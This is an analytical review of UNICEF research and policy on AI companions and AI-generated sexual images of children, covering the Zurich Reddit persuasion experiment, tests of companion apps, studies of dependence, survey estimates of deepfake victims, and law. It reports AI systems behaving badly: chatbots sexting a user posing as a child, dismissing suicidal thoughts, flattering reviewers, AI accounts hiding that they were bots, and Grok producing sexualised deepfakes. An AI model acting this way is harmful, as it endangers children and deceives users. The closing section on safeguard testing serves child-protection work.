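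Vosloo and Aptel report that human reviewers tend to give higher scores to models that flatter them somewhat, which gives developers a reason to build flattering models. Meta lets anyone create a persona, such as a coach or a friend, and share it with others. Vosloo and Aptel expect general chatbots to start checking in on users unprompted, as companions already do. They think this could help a child who has little guidance at home. But they worry that a shy child might end up talking only to chatbots, and that children from cultures where refusing an offer is rude may find a chatbot's prompts hard to resist. It would be interesting for UNICEF to test the point about culture, since so much of the research comes from the United States and Britain.

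### The Zurich experiment

The evidence on persuasion comes mainly from an experiment that University of Zurich researchers ran on Reddit without the users' consent. For months, their AI accounts posed as people on Change My View, a forum where users post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Users award a "delta" to a comment that changes their mind, and the researchers measured persuasion as the share of comments that earned one. In their draft results, about 3 per cent of human comments earned a delta, compared with between 9 and 18 per cent of AI comments, depending on how the researchers had set up the AI. The claim that the AI comments were three to six times as persuasive as human ones comes from these figures.

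Vosloo and Aptel attribute much of the bots' success to personalisation. The bots inferred characteristics such as age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from users' profiles and adapted their arguments accordingly. The draft results give this explanation little support, because personalised comments earned deltas about 18 per cent of the time and AI comments without personalisation about 17 per cent. The AI may simply have written good arguments quickly. Vosloo and Aptel also cite better evidence for their point, a controlled study of debates in which an AI system became more persuasive when it had information about its human opponents.

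The researchers did not study children, as Vosloo and Aptel acknowledge. The forum's users had also asked strangers to change their minds. A delta records what someone says at the time rather than what they believe a month later. The bots hid that they were software, whereas a child who opens a companion app usually knows, at least in principle, that it is AI. A companion would also influence a child differently, through months of friendly conversation rather than one well-argued comment. The experiment makes it more plausible that chatbots could shape children's opinions, but it does not show by how much.

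### What Firmino found in companion apps

Samia Firmino spent a year researching more than 100 AI companions for a thesis at the Geneva Graduate Institute and analysed 11 of them in depth. In July 2025, Steven Vosloo interviewed her for Innocenti about the research.

Firmino told the apps she tested that she was a child. Most of the replies raised serious safety concerns, and some apps began explicitly sexual conversations straight away. One chatbot acknowledged that the law forbade this but started sexting anyway. Other replies were incoherent. Only one chatbot responded protectively. It asked for her age, adjusted its answers and urged her to report harmful behaviour, which makes it hard for other companies to argue that such protection is technically impossible.

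Most of the apps relied on a self-declared age, a basic email sign-up or open guest access. Only a few combined an age declaration with email verification, which would not stop a child who has an email address. Firmino also found that about 28 per cent of the apps featured hyper-feminised characters designed for romance or sex, while about 1 per cent had male equivalents. She thinks endlessly compliant female characters could teach boys a distorted view of relationships and pressure girls to match these characters.

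Firmino and Vosloo report that companion apps routinely collect photos, voice notes, locations, health details and information about sexual behaviour. Many advertise completely private chats, yet some companies admit to using sensitive data to train models or improve advertising. None of the companies behind the reviewed apps disclosed an assessment of their app's effects on data protection or children's rights. This is a bad sign, but they may still have done assessments, because European data protection law requires them for high-risk processing but does not require companies to publish them.

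Eleven apps is a small sample, and Firmino does not explain in the interview how she chose them. Even if she had picked them at random, finding one protective app out of 11 would be compatible with a true share anywhere from almost zero to about 40 per cent. The tests are also old for this industry. Fraser, Szczuka and Ciriello (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intimacy*, say that regulators have responded unusually quickly since then, and think that leading companies, notably OpenAI, have become stricter too. Firmino's results are good evidence that children could easily access dangerous apps in 2025, but weak evidence of how a typical companion would respond to a child at the end of 2026.

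### Does constant approval lead to dependence?

Firmino's other concern is that a child may come to prefer an AI companion to friends, a harm that would be slower to develop and harder to test. The companion accepts whatever the child says and is always available, while friends argue, get bored and want something in return. With less practice at handling disagreement, the child would then find real friendships harder, making the companion more attractive. Firmino thinks emotional dependency or narcissistic traits could follow, and others fear more loneliness and poorer mental health.

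Neugnot-Cerioli draws on developmental science to argue that a friend's unexpected reaction prompts a teenager to revise an assumption or try a different approach. Children and Screens' *AI Social Companions and Youth* likewise describes adolescence as a critical period for learning social skills. A chatbot that nearly always agrees offers few unexpected reactions. Companies may build such a chatbot unintentionally if they tune their models to keep people chatting.

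One experiment suggests that adolescents are drawn to chatbots that act like friends. Kim and colleagues (2025), whose work Neugnot-Cerioli cites, recruited 284 pairs of parents and adolescents aged 11 to 15. Each participant read two versions of a chat about an everyday social problem. In one, the chatbot wrote like a caring friend, and in the other, it made clear that it was not human and kept to information. Adolescents more often preferred the friendly version, and those who did had poorer relationships with family and peers, and more stress and anxiety, than the other adolescents. Because participants only read transcripts, the study could not show whether anyone would become dependent on a chatbot.

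One of the better studies of what happens after weeks of chatbot use looked at adults. In this experiment by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, nearly 1,000 people used ChatGPT for four weeks. Those who used it most each day tended to be lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable by the end. The researchers randomly assigned people to text or voice and to different kinds of conversation, but participants decided how long to chat, so it is unclear whether heavy use made people lonely or lonely people used it more.

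An earlier study in China suggests that the second explanation deserves more attention. Huang and colleagues (2024) surveyed 3,843 adolescents twice. Mental health problems in the first survey predicted dependence on AI in the second, but dependence on AI did not predict later mental health problems. Two surveys are too few to show what happens over a whole adolescence, and the adolescents answered about AI in general rather than companions. Still, the result is evidence against the fear that dependence on AI leads to mental health problems.

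There is fairly good evidence that troubled teenagers are drawn to friendly chatbots, but poor evidence that the chatbots cause their troubles. Neugnot-Cerioli acknowledges that research on short- and long-term effects lags behind the products. Firmino and Vosloo mention reports of AI companions dismissing a teenager's suicidal thoughts or encouraging violence against parents. Such reports cannot show how often this happens, but they are reason enough to require chatbots to direct children in danger to human help.

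### The case for isolated children

Children drawn to AI companions because they lack friends may also have the most to gain from them. The American Institute for Boys and Men (2025), a research organisation, lists the hoped-for benefits as support at any hour without judgement, a place to practise social skills, and relief from loneliness. It expects companions to affect isolated, neurodivergent and distressed boys and men the most, and proposes that companies prove a companion's value before scaling it up.

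Firmino cites a study in which children disclosed more about their mental health to a friendly-looking robot than to an adult, as evidence that children treat machines like people. The finding also suggests that a child could tell a well-designed chatbot about a problem they would hide from a parent or teacher. The chatbot may do a great deal of good if it then encourages the child to talk to a counsellor, but if it offers itself as a replacement, the child may go longer without telling an adult.

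Neugnot-Cerioli also reports that 35 per cent of British children aged 9 to 17 said chatting with a chatbot felt like talking to a friend, as did 50 per cent of those with special educational needs or certain health conditions. The figures don't show whether these children were better or worse off. The experts she consulted were more confident in chatbots with a clear purpose, such as rehearsing a difficult conversation, than in open-ended companionship. A trial could compare the two kinds of chatbot among isolated teenagers and count their contacts with other people some months later. Short-term relief from loneliness would be an inadequate measure, since a companion could provide it every evening while the teenager's friendships dwindled.

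### What UNICEF wants: conditions or a ban?

In June 2026, UNICEF published a policy brief on chatbots and companions and separate recommendations for business. The brief, *When AI becomes a friend* (2026), compares regulation in six jurisdictions as of May 2026 and identifies priority actions on safeguards, accountability and oversight. UNICEF observes that few jurisdictions have rules specific to chatbots, and wants governments to prevent harm rather than react to it. It also gives roles to businesses, parents, educators and communities. The business recommendations are for companies across the AI life cycle, including those that develop models and those that deploy them in products. UNICEF based the recommendations on international best practice and warns companies not to use them as a checklist for complying with national law.

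Fraser and colleagues list Australia, California and New York among the places that already have enforceable rules. California's law, for example, requires companies to remind users they know to be minors, every three hours, that they are talking to AI and should take a break. Such a reminder costs companies little and is easy to check, but it would do little to reduce dependence in a teenager who already knows the companion is software and likes it anyway.

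While preparing version 3.0 of its guidance, which now covers AI companions, UNICEF repeated its advice that chatbots should disclose that they are not human, and proposed that companies should never intentionally design them to create emotional dependency. It also said chatbots should stop risky conversations and direct children who disclose a risk of harm to support. UNICEF wanted child safety laws to cover these systems. It also wanted a ban, like the one in the European Union's AI Act, on any AI that harms children by manipulating or persuading them.

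Two of these proposals have gaps. A company that tunes its chatbot to maximise time spent may create dependency without intending to, and intent would be hard to prove. A prohibition that depends on harm takes effect only after a child has suffered, which fits poorly with UNICEF's later call for prevention. A rule against particular features, such as messages pleading with a child not to leave, would be easier to enforce.

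Common Sense Media wants a simpler rule, that nobody under 18 should use AI companions. It took this position in 2025 after testing companion products with Stanford researchers. The products readily produced sexual content and dangerous advice, and the organization judged that the risks to minors outweighed any benefits. Firmino's results are consistent with that judgment.

UNICEF has asked for conditions on children's access rather than a general ban. Vosloo and Aptel call for clear age limits to protect younger children, and for consent rules that older children and their parents can understand. They also want "red lines" where the technology should not be available to children at all. Participants at UNICEF's July 2026 workshop with industry gave clearer reasons for stopping short of a ban. They objected that bans can neglect children's rights to participate and to get information, and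 they raised privacy and fairness problems with age checks, singling out biometrics and credit cards. These are the participants' views, and businesses have an obvious interest in avoiding bans, but the concern for children's other rights is consistent with the Convention on the Rights of the Child.

The two positions are closer than they look. Vosloo and Aptel also say that companies should withhold aspects of the technology from children when in doubt. Nearly every long-term effect of companions is in doubt, so a government that took this literally would withhold most companion features from minors. Both approaches also need age checks that work. The case for a ban is strongest for apps built around romance or sexual role play, where the danger is plain and children would lose little. It is weaker for general chatbots, because a ban would also take away help with homework and information.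 Conditions on how general chatbots behave make more sense.

### The political response in 2026

Governments discussed the issue at the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. In his opening speech, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for an AI Child Safety Pledge and said that "no child should be a guinea pig for unregulated AI". The next day, France, Spain, UNICEF and other partners launched the Coalition for Children's Rights and Protection in the Age of Artificial Intelligence.

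UN News' *New coalition puts children's rights at the centre of the AI age* (2026) lists 17 countries that had signed on, including Brazil, Canada, Indonesia, Japan and Kenya. UNICEF's *Coalition launched to advance children's rights in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) also gives 17 but includes Sweden, which is not on the UN News list. Neither the United States nor China is on that list, although their companies make most of the leading chatbots. The European Union's support partly makes up for this, because American companies have to follow its rules to sell there.

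Members promised to develop practical guidance, share evidence and give children a say in how companies design AI and governments oversee it. They will take this work to the next Global Dialogue, in New York in May 2027. Campaigners wanted a clearer statement of who is responsible. Euronews' *Profit over safety* (2026) reports that more than 100 groups said AI companies, rather than parents, should be responsible for keeping children safe. A joint statement published in July by the 5Rights Foundation (2026), a children's rights charity, identified acute risks when companies present general-purpose chatbots as companions.

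UNICEF's executive director, Catherine Russell, has since pressed governments directly. On 10 November, she told leaders that technology was reshaping childhood faster than safeguards could keep pace (Russell, 2026, *Unicef Executive Director Catherine Russell Remarks At the Paris Peace Forum*). On 1 December, at a Reuters conference in New York, she called for stronger government oversight of AI, according to Daily Sabah's *UNICEF chief urges tighter AI regulation to protect children* (2026). Her request goes further than the coalition's promises of guidance and shared evidence, which do not commit any member to passing a law.

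## AI-generated sexual images of children

UNICEF warned in its 2023 brief that people were using generative AI to make photo-realistic child sexual abuse material. The volume was "still relatively small", but researchers expected it to grow as the tools improved. UNICEF feared that large numbers of fake images would take police time away from cases with real victims and make those victims harder to identify.

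The forecast of growth was right. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British hotline, confirmed 3,440 AI-made abuse videos in 2025, up from 13 in 2024. *Deepfake Abuse Is Abuse* (2026), an article by the news agency IPS, cites a rise in the United States from 4,700 cases in 2023 to over 67,000 in 2024. IPS describes these as technology-facilitated abuse in general, but the numbers match the reports involving generative AI received by the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the American clearing house. Such counts are a poor guide to the number of victims, because one offender can make thousands of files, and a company that starts scanning its servers can raise the total without any new crime.

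UNICEF's *Deepfake abuse is abuse* (2026), a statement issued in New York on 4 February, reports that at least 1.2 million children in 11 countries had "disclosed having had their images manipulated into sexually explicit deepfakes" within a year. In some of the countries, the figure was one child in 25. A deepfake is an image, video or recording made or altered with AI to look or sound real. UNICEF classes all sexualised images of children generated or manipulated with AI as child sexual abuse material. UNICEF's *Artificial Intelligence and Child Sexual Abuse and Exploitation* (2026), an issue brief from the same month, calls the spread of tools for making such images a significant escalation in the risks to children.

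### How UNICEF reached 1.2 million

The estimate comes from the Disrupting Harm household survey of about 1,000 internet-using children per country. Children answered a list of questions about how often certain things had happened to them in the past year. One item was "Someone used Artificial Intelligence to create fake sexual images or videos of me." UNICEF counted every answer from "rarely" to "very often" as a yes. It then scaled up each country's result:

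Estimated victims = share answering yes × number of children aged 12–17 × share of those children who are online

ECPAT, INTERPOL and UNICEF's *Disrupting Harm in Mexico* (2026) reports that 14 of 1,027 children surveyed said they had been victims of AI-generated sexual images. From this, UNICEF estimates that there are about 180,000 victims in the country, so each of the 14 represents nearly 13,000 children.

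The February statement gave no national figures. UNICEF Innocenti published them for nine countries in September, in UNICEF's *Through Children's Eyes* (2026).

| Country | Children reporting AI-made sexual images of them (%) | Estimated number |
|---|---|---|
| North Macedonia | 4.3 | 5,277 |
| Dominican Republic | 4.1 | 47,364 |
| Brazil | 3.0 | 501,666 |
| Colombia | 2.2 | 95,968 |
| Mexico | 1.4 | 179,625 |
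| Pakistan | 1.2 | 280,468 |
| Armenia | 0.6 | 1,195 |
| Serbia | 0.6 | 2,254 |
| Montenegro | 0.4 | 195 |

These add up to 1.1 million. UNICEF's June snapshot of AI use also covered Jordan, which is presumably the tenth country. The eleventh is probably Morocco or Tunisia, the only other countries that INTERPOL lists for this phase of the project.

The figure of one in 25 comes from North Macedonia and the Dominican Republic, which together account for less than 5 per cent of the nine-country total. Across all nine countries, the rate is about one in 50 children online. IPS took one in 25 as the overall rate, which is roughly double the nine-country rate.

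Even the national rates are imprecise. A result of 4 per cent among 1,000 children means about 40 said yes. The standard error is √(0.04 × 0.96 / 1,000), or about 0.6 percentage points, so the 95 per cent margin is roughly 1.2 points either way. The true rate could be anywhere from one in 36 to one in 19. The real margin is wider because interviewers visited clusters of nearby homes, where children may have similar experiences.

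Brazil, Pakistan and Mexico account for 86 per cent of the nine-country total, based on only about 55 children who answered yes. If each survey had been a simple random sample, the total of 1.1 million would have a margin of error of around 260,000. "At least 1.2 million" therefore makes a central estimate sound like a minimum. It is also misleading to write that 1.2 million children "disclosed" anything, since fewer than 200 did so across the nine countries.

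### Is the estimate too low or too high?

The estimate is probably too low. UNICEF Innocenti points out that a child may not know that a fake exists. A child who does know may not tell an interviewer. The survey also left out children under 12 and those without internet access. The interviews ended in early 2025, before most of the growth that the British hotline recorded.

UNICEF gives less attention to reasons why the estimate could be too high. A child may have heard a rumour about a fake without seeing it. Children also cannot easily tell whether someone used AI or ordinary photo editing. A young woman in Montenegro, whose account UNICEF Innocenti uses to illustrate this kind of abuse, said that someone had put her head on another person's body, which people could do long before generative AI. Although the choice of software hardly matters to her, it affects any estimate of how much AI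 has added to this abuse.

Estimates of rare events are also sensitive to careless answers. If one child in 100 misread the question or tapped the wrong button, a sample of 1,000 would include about ten false yes answers. Pakistan's 1.2 per cent amounts to only about 12 yes answers in a sample that size. False no answers would lower the count by far less, because there are few true cases to miss.

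Another oddity in Pakistan's results is that 1.2 per cent of children reported an AI fake, but only 0.1 per cent said that anyone had shared sexual images of them without permission. Perhaps blackmailers made fakes and never posted them, or children did not think of fakes as images of themselves. Children may also have misunderstood the question. A follow-up question about how the child found out about the image would help to separate these explanations.

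It is unclear which errors are larger. The survey is good evidence that this happens to many children, probably hundreds of thousands a year in these countries, but it should not be used to rank the countries. UNICEF Innocenti warns against such comparisons because children are more willing to talk about abuse in some places than in others.

Police figures cannot show how many children are affected. Across the 21 countries in the project's two phases, children reported fewer than 1 per cent of cases of technology-facilitated abuse to the police, a social worker or a helpline, and told nobody about 41 per cent. Those percentages cover seven kinds of abuse but not AI fakes, as does UNICEF Innocenti's estimate that 20 million children suffer such abuse in a year.

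UNICEF's figures on mental health show that victims were four times as likely as other children to self-harm. UNICEF says that fabricated images can do as much damage as real ones. Its interviews support this, with young people describing shame, stigma and fear of who might see the pictures, but nobody in the project has measured whether the damage is as great.

### Sextortion

Sextortion is blackmail that uses sexual images, usually to get money or more images. The 2023 brief cited an FBI alert about a rise in reports of blackmailers using AI to make explicit images from ordinary photos, including photos of minors. Previously, a blackmailer usually had to persuade a child to send an explicit picture, or steal one. Warning children not to share intimate photos is still sensible, but it does not stop blackmailers from using ordinary photos they find online, such as school portraits.

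UNICEF Innocenti estimates that 1.5 million children in the nine countries were threatened or blackmailed to engage in sexual activities within a year. For about 1.2 million of them, the threat was to distribute sexual images of them. This estimate comes from a different question than the deepfake estimate, though the two are easy to confuse. The body of *Through Children's Eyes* describes these children as "a further 1.2 million", but according to the appendix they are already included in the 1.5 million.

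The survey did not include a question on whether the images in these threats were fake, so it cannot show how much sextortion now depends on AI. In Mexico, 19 children said someone had threatened to share sexual images of them, and the most common demand was for more images. A child who gives in to a threat based on a fake image may therefore send the blackmailer real ones.

Mexican federal law does not explicitly criminalize the sexual extortion of children. The lower house approved a bill on the subject in November 2022, but the Senate had not passed it by April 2026. The bill treats sextortion as violence against women, and ECPAT, INTERPOL and UNICEF worry that it would leave boys without adequate protection.

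### Images of children who do not exist

UNICEF argues that AI-generated sexual images of children are abuse material. When an image shows a recognisable child, someone has used that child's face and identity without consent, and the child suffers the consequences at school and at home. The case is harder to make when the child does not exist, but UNICEF argues that these images still normalise the sexual exploitation of children, fuel demand, and make it harder for police to find children who need help.

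The strongest legal objection comes from the US Supreme Court's ruling in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), which struck down a federal ban on images that merely appear to show minors in sexual situations. The Court had earlier allowed bans on abuse images of real children because producing them requires abusing a child. If no child took part, it reasoned, the state would be punishing people for what an image might lead someone else to do, and a tendency to encourage crime was not enough to justify banning speech. The ruling did not protect obscene material, and the Court treated altered pictures of identifiable children separately because they affect real people.

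This is a serious objection to the arguments about normalisation and demand. Both are plausible, but UNICEF's statement offers no evidence for either. The argument about police work is stronger. In 2002, the Court found the claim that fakes would make real abuse hard to prosecute insufficient, but convincing fakes were mostly hypothetical then. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote separately that the government might have a good enough reason to restrict such images if technology ever let offenders escape conviction by claiming that real images were computer-made. Investigators now have to work out whether a photo-realistic image shows a real child in danger, and the time they spend on fakes delays help for children who need it.

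It is also hard to be sure that an AI image involves no real child. According to the 2023 brief, some image models had been trained on existing abuse material and on photos of children from public social media accounts. Survivors have good reason to object to this use of their images, even if nobody can recognise them in the result.

The case for banning photo-realistic images is strong, because police could mistake them for photographs of real children who need rescuing. The case is much weaker for cartoons, which don't create that problem. UNICEF's definition covers any sexualised image made with AI, and "sexualised" is broader than "sexually explicit". A legislature that copied the wording into criminal law would have to decide whether it covered drawings, art or a picture of a teenager in swimwear.

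### When the offender is a classmate

Many people who abuse children through technology are children themselves. In the nine countries UNICEF Innocenti studied, someone under 18 was responsible in 27 per cent of instances and an adult in 34 per cent; in the rest, the offender's age was unknown. These figures exclude AI fakes, so they do not measure how many deepfake makers are teenagers, but schools are an obvious setting for deepfakes. In Mexico, children had first met the offender at school in 39 per cent of cases, and a social worker there described Instagram groups in which pupils expose and humiliate one another.

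In its February statement, UNICEF asks governments to criminalise creating, procuring, possessing and distributing AI-generated CSAM. It does not say what should happen when the person who made the image is 13. In Mexico, criminal responsibility starts at 12, and federal law has no exemption even for teenagers who voluntarily share sexual pictures of themselves. Disrupting Harm found no direct evidence that teenagers had been prosecuted for this. But if Mexico simply added AI images to its existing offences, a pupil who faked a picture of a classmate could be charged under a law written with adult offenders in mind.

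A child would face milder consequences than an adult. Mexican youth courts can impose reprimands, community service or special programmes, and can order full-time custody only from the age of 14 and only for serious offences. ECPAT, INTERPOL and UNICEF want support to come before punishment, and UNICEF Innocenti recommends early assessment and therapy for children with harmful sexual behaviour.

This approach is sensible, provided that the victim still gets help when the offender is treated leniently. A school can separate the two pupils and get the images removed without waiting for a prosecutor. UNICEF should also ask for clear exceptions to the new criminal offences it proposes. Otherwise, a child who keeps a fake image as evidence, or receives one unasked in a group chat, could be guilty of possession.

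### What UNICEF asks of governments and platforms

Besides wider definitions and new offences, UNICEF wants governments to make companies look for risks to children before harm occurs. Afrooz Kaviani Johnson, a UNICEF child protection specialist, told IPS that the law should require child rights impact assessments and safety by design, which means building in protections before release. *Through Children's Eyes* also calls for substantial fines for companies that fail to take reasonable steps, and for regulators with enough technical expertise to enforce the rules.

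Mexico's federal law falls well short of this. Its definition of abuse material excludes digitally generated content, including anything made with AI, and realistic images of children who do not exist. Platforms are not liable for abuse material that their users circulate. Some states may have stricter rules, since each of the 32 has its own penal code and the researchers examined provisions in only two.

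The Take It Down Act, which the United States passed in 2025, makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, including AI-made forgeries. Penalties are higher when the victim is a minor. Since May 2026, platforms have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request.

UNICEF asks more of platforms than the American law does. It wants them to prevent the material from circulating, and to invest in detection so that they can remove it immediately rather than "days after a report". Under the law, the process starts only once somebody complains, and a picture could spread through a whole school before the 48-hour deadline expires. However, a 48-hour limit is easy to enforce, while a duty to "prevent circulation" leaves unclear what counts as failure.

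Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, shows why UNICEF is worried about image tools inside social media. It produced large numbers of sexualised deepfakes at users' request. After an international backlash, X announced in January 2026 that it would limit the image generator to paying subscribers. Britain and the European Union opened investigations, and French prosecutors raided X's offices. Charging for access reduces the number of people who can make such images, but does not stop subscribers from making them. Blocking the images themselves would be closer to safety by design.

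Detection also raises a privacy problem. UNICEF wants platforms to look proactively for abuse material "in privacy-preserving ways", but does not explain how this would work on encrypted services, where the company cannot read messages. WhatsApp, which encrypts private chats, was involved in 29 per cent of the social media cases in the 21 countries. Scanning messages on the user's phone before encryption would catch some offenders, but would also mean inspecting everyone else's private messages. UNICEF would have a stronger case if it said whether it considers such scanning acceptable.

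### Testing models for output that is illegal to create

UNICEF asks AI developers to build in safeguards against misuse. These matter most for open models, which anyone can download and run. UNICEF USA's *UNICEF Urges Action to Protect Children from AI-Generated Sexual Content* (2026) cites the issue brief's observation that less than five years ago most image models were proprietary and needed a lot of computing power and expertise, whereas open ones now run on consumer hardware. A company can fix a model that runs on its own servers, but once it has released an open model, it cannot recall the copies or stop users from removing the safeguards, so it has to do most of its testing before release.

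Testing a safeguard directly means trying to defeat it, but a tester who succeeds may have created and possessed illegal material, and in many countries good intentions are not a legal defence. Developers therefore tend to rely on indirect checks, such as whether a model refuses a written request. These checks show little about what an open model could produce after someone has removed its safeguards.

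UNICEF's requests could make this worse, because a government that criminalises the creation of AI-generated CSAM without an exemption also criminalises the most informative test. In November 2025, the British government proposed such an exemption in an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill, which would let authorised AI developers and child protection bodies test models for this kind of output. The exemption has to be narrow, or offenders will exploit it by claiming to be researchers. It would need to name the authorised testers and require them to work on secure systems and destroy whatever the model produces.
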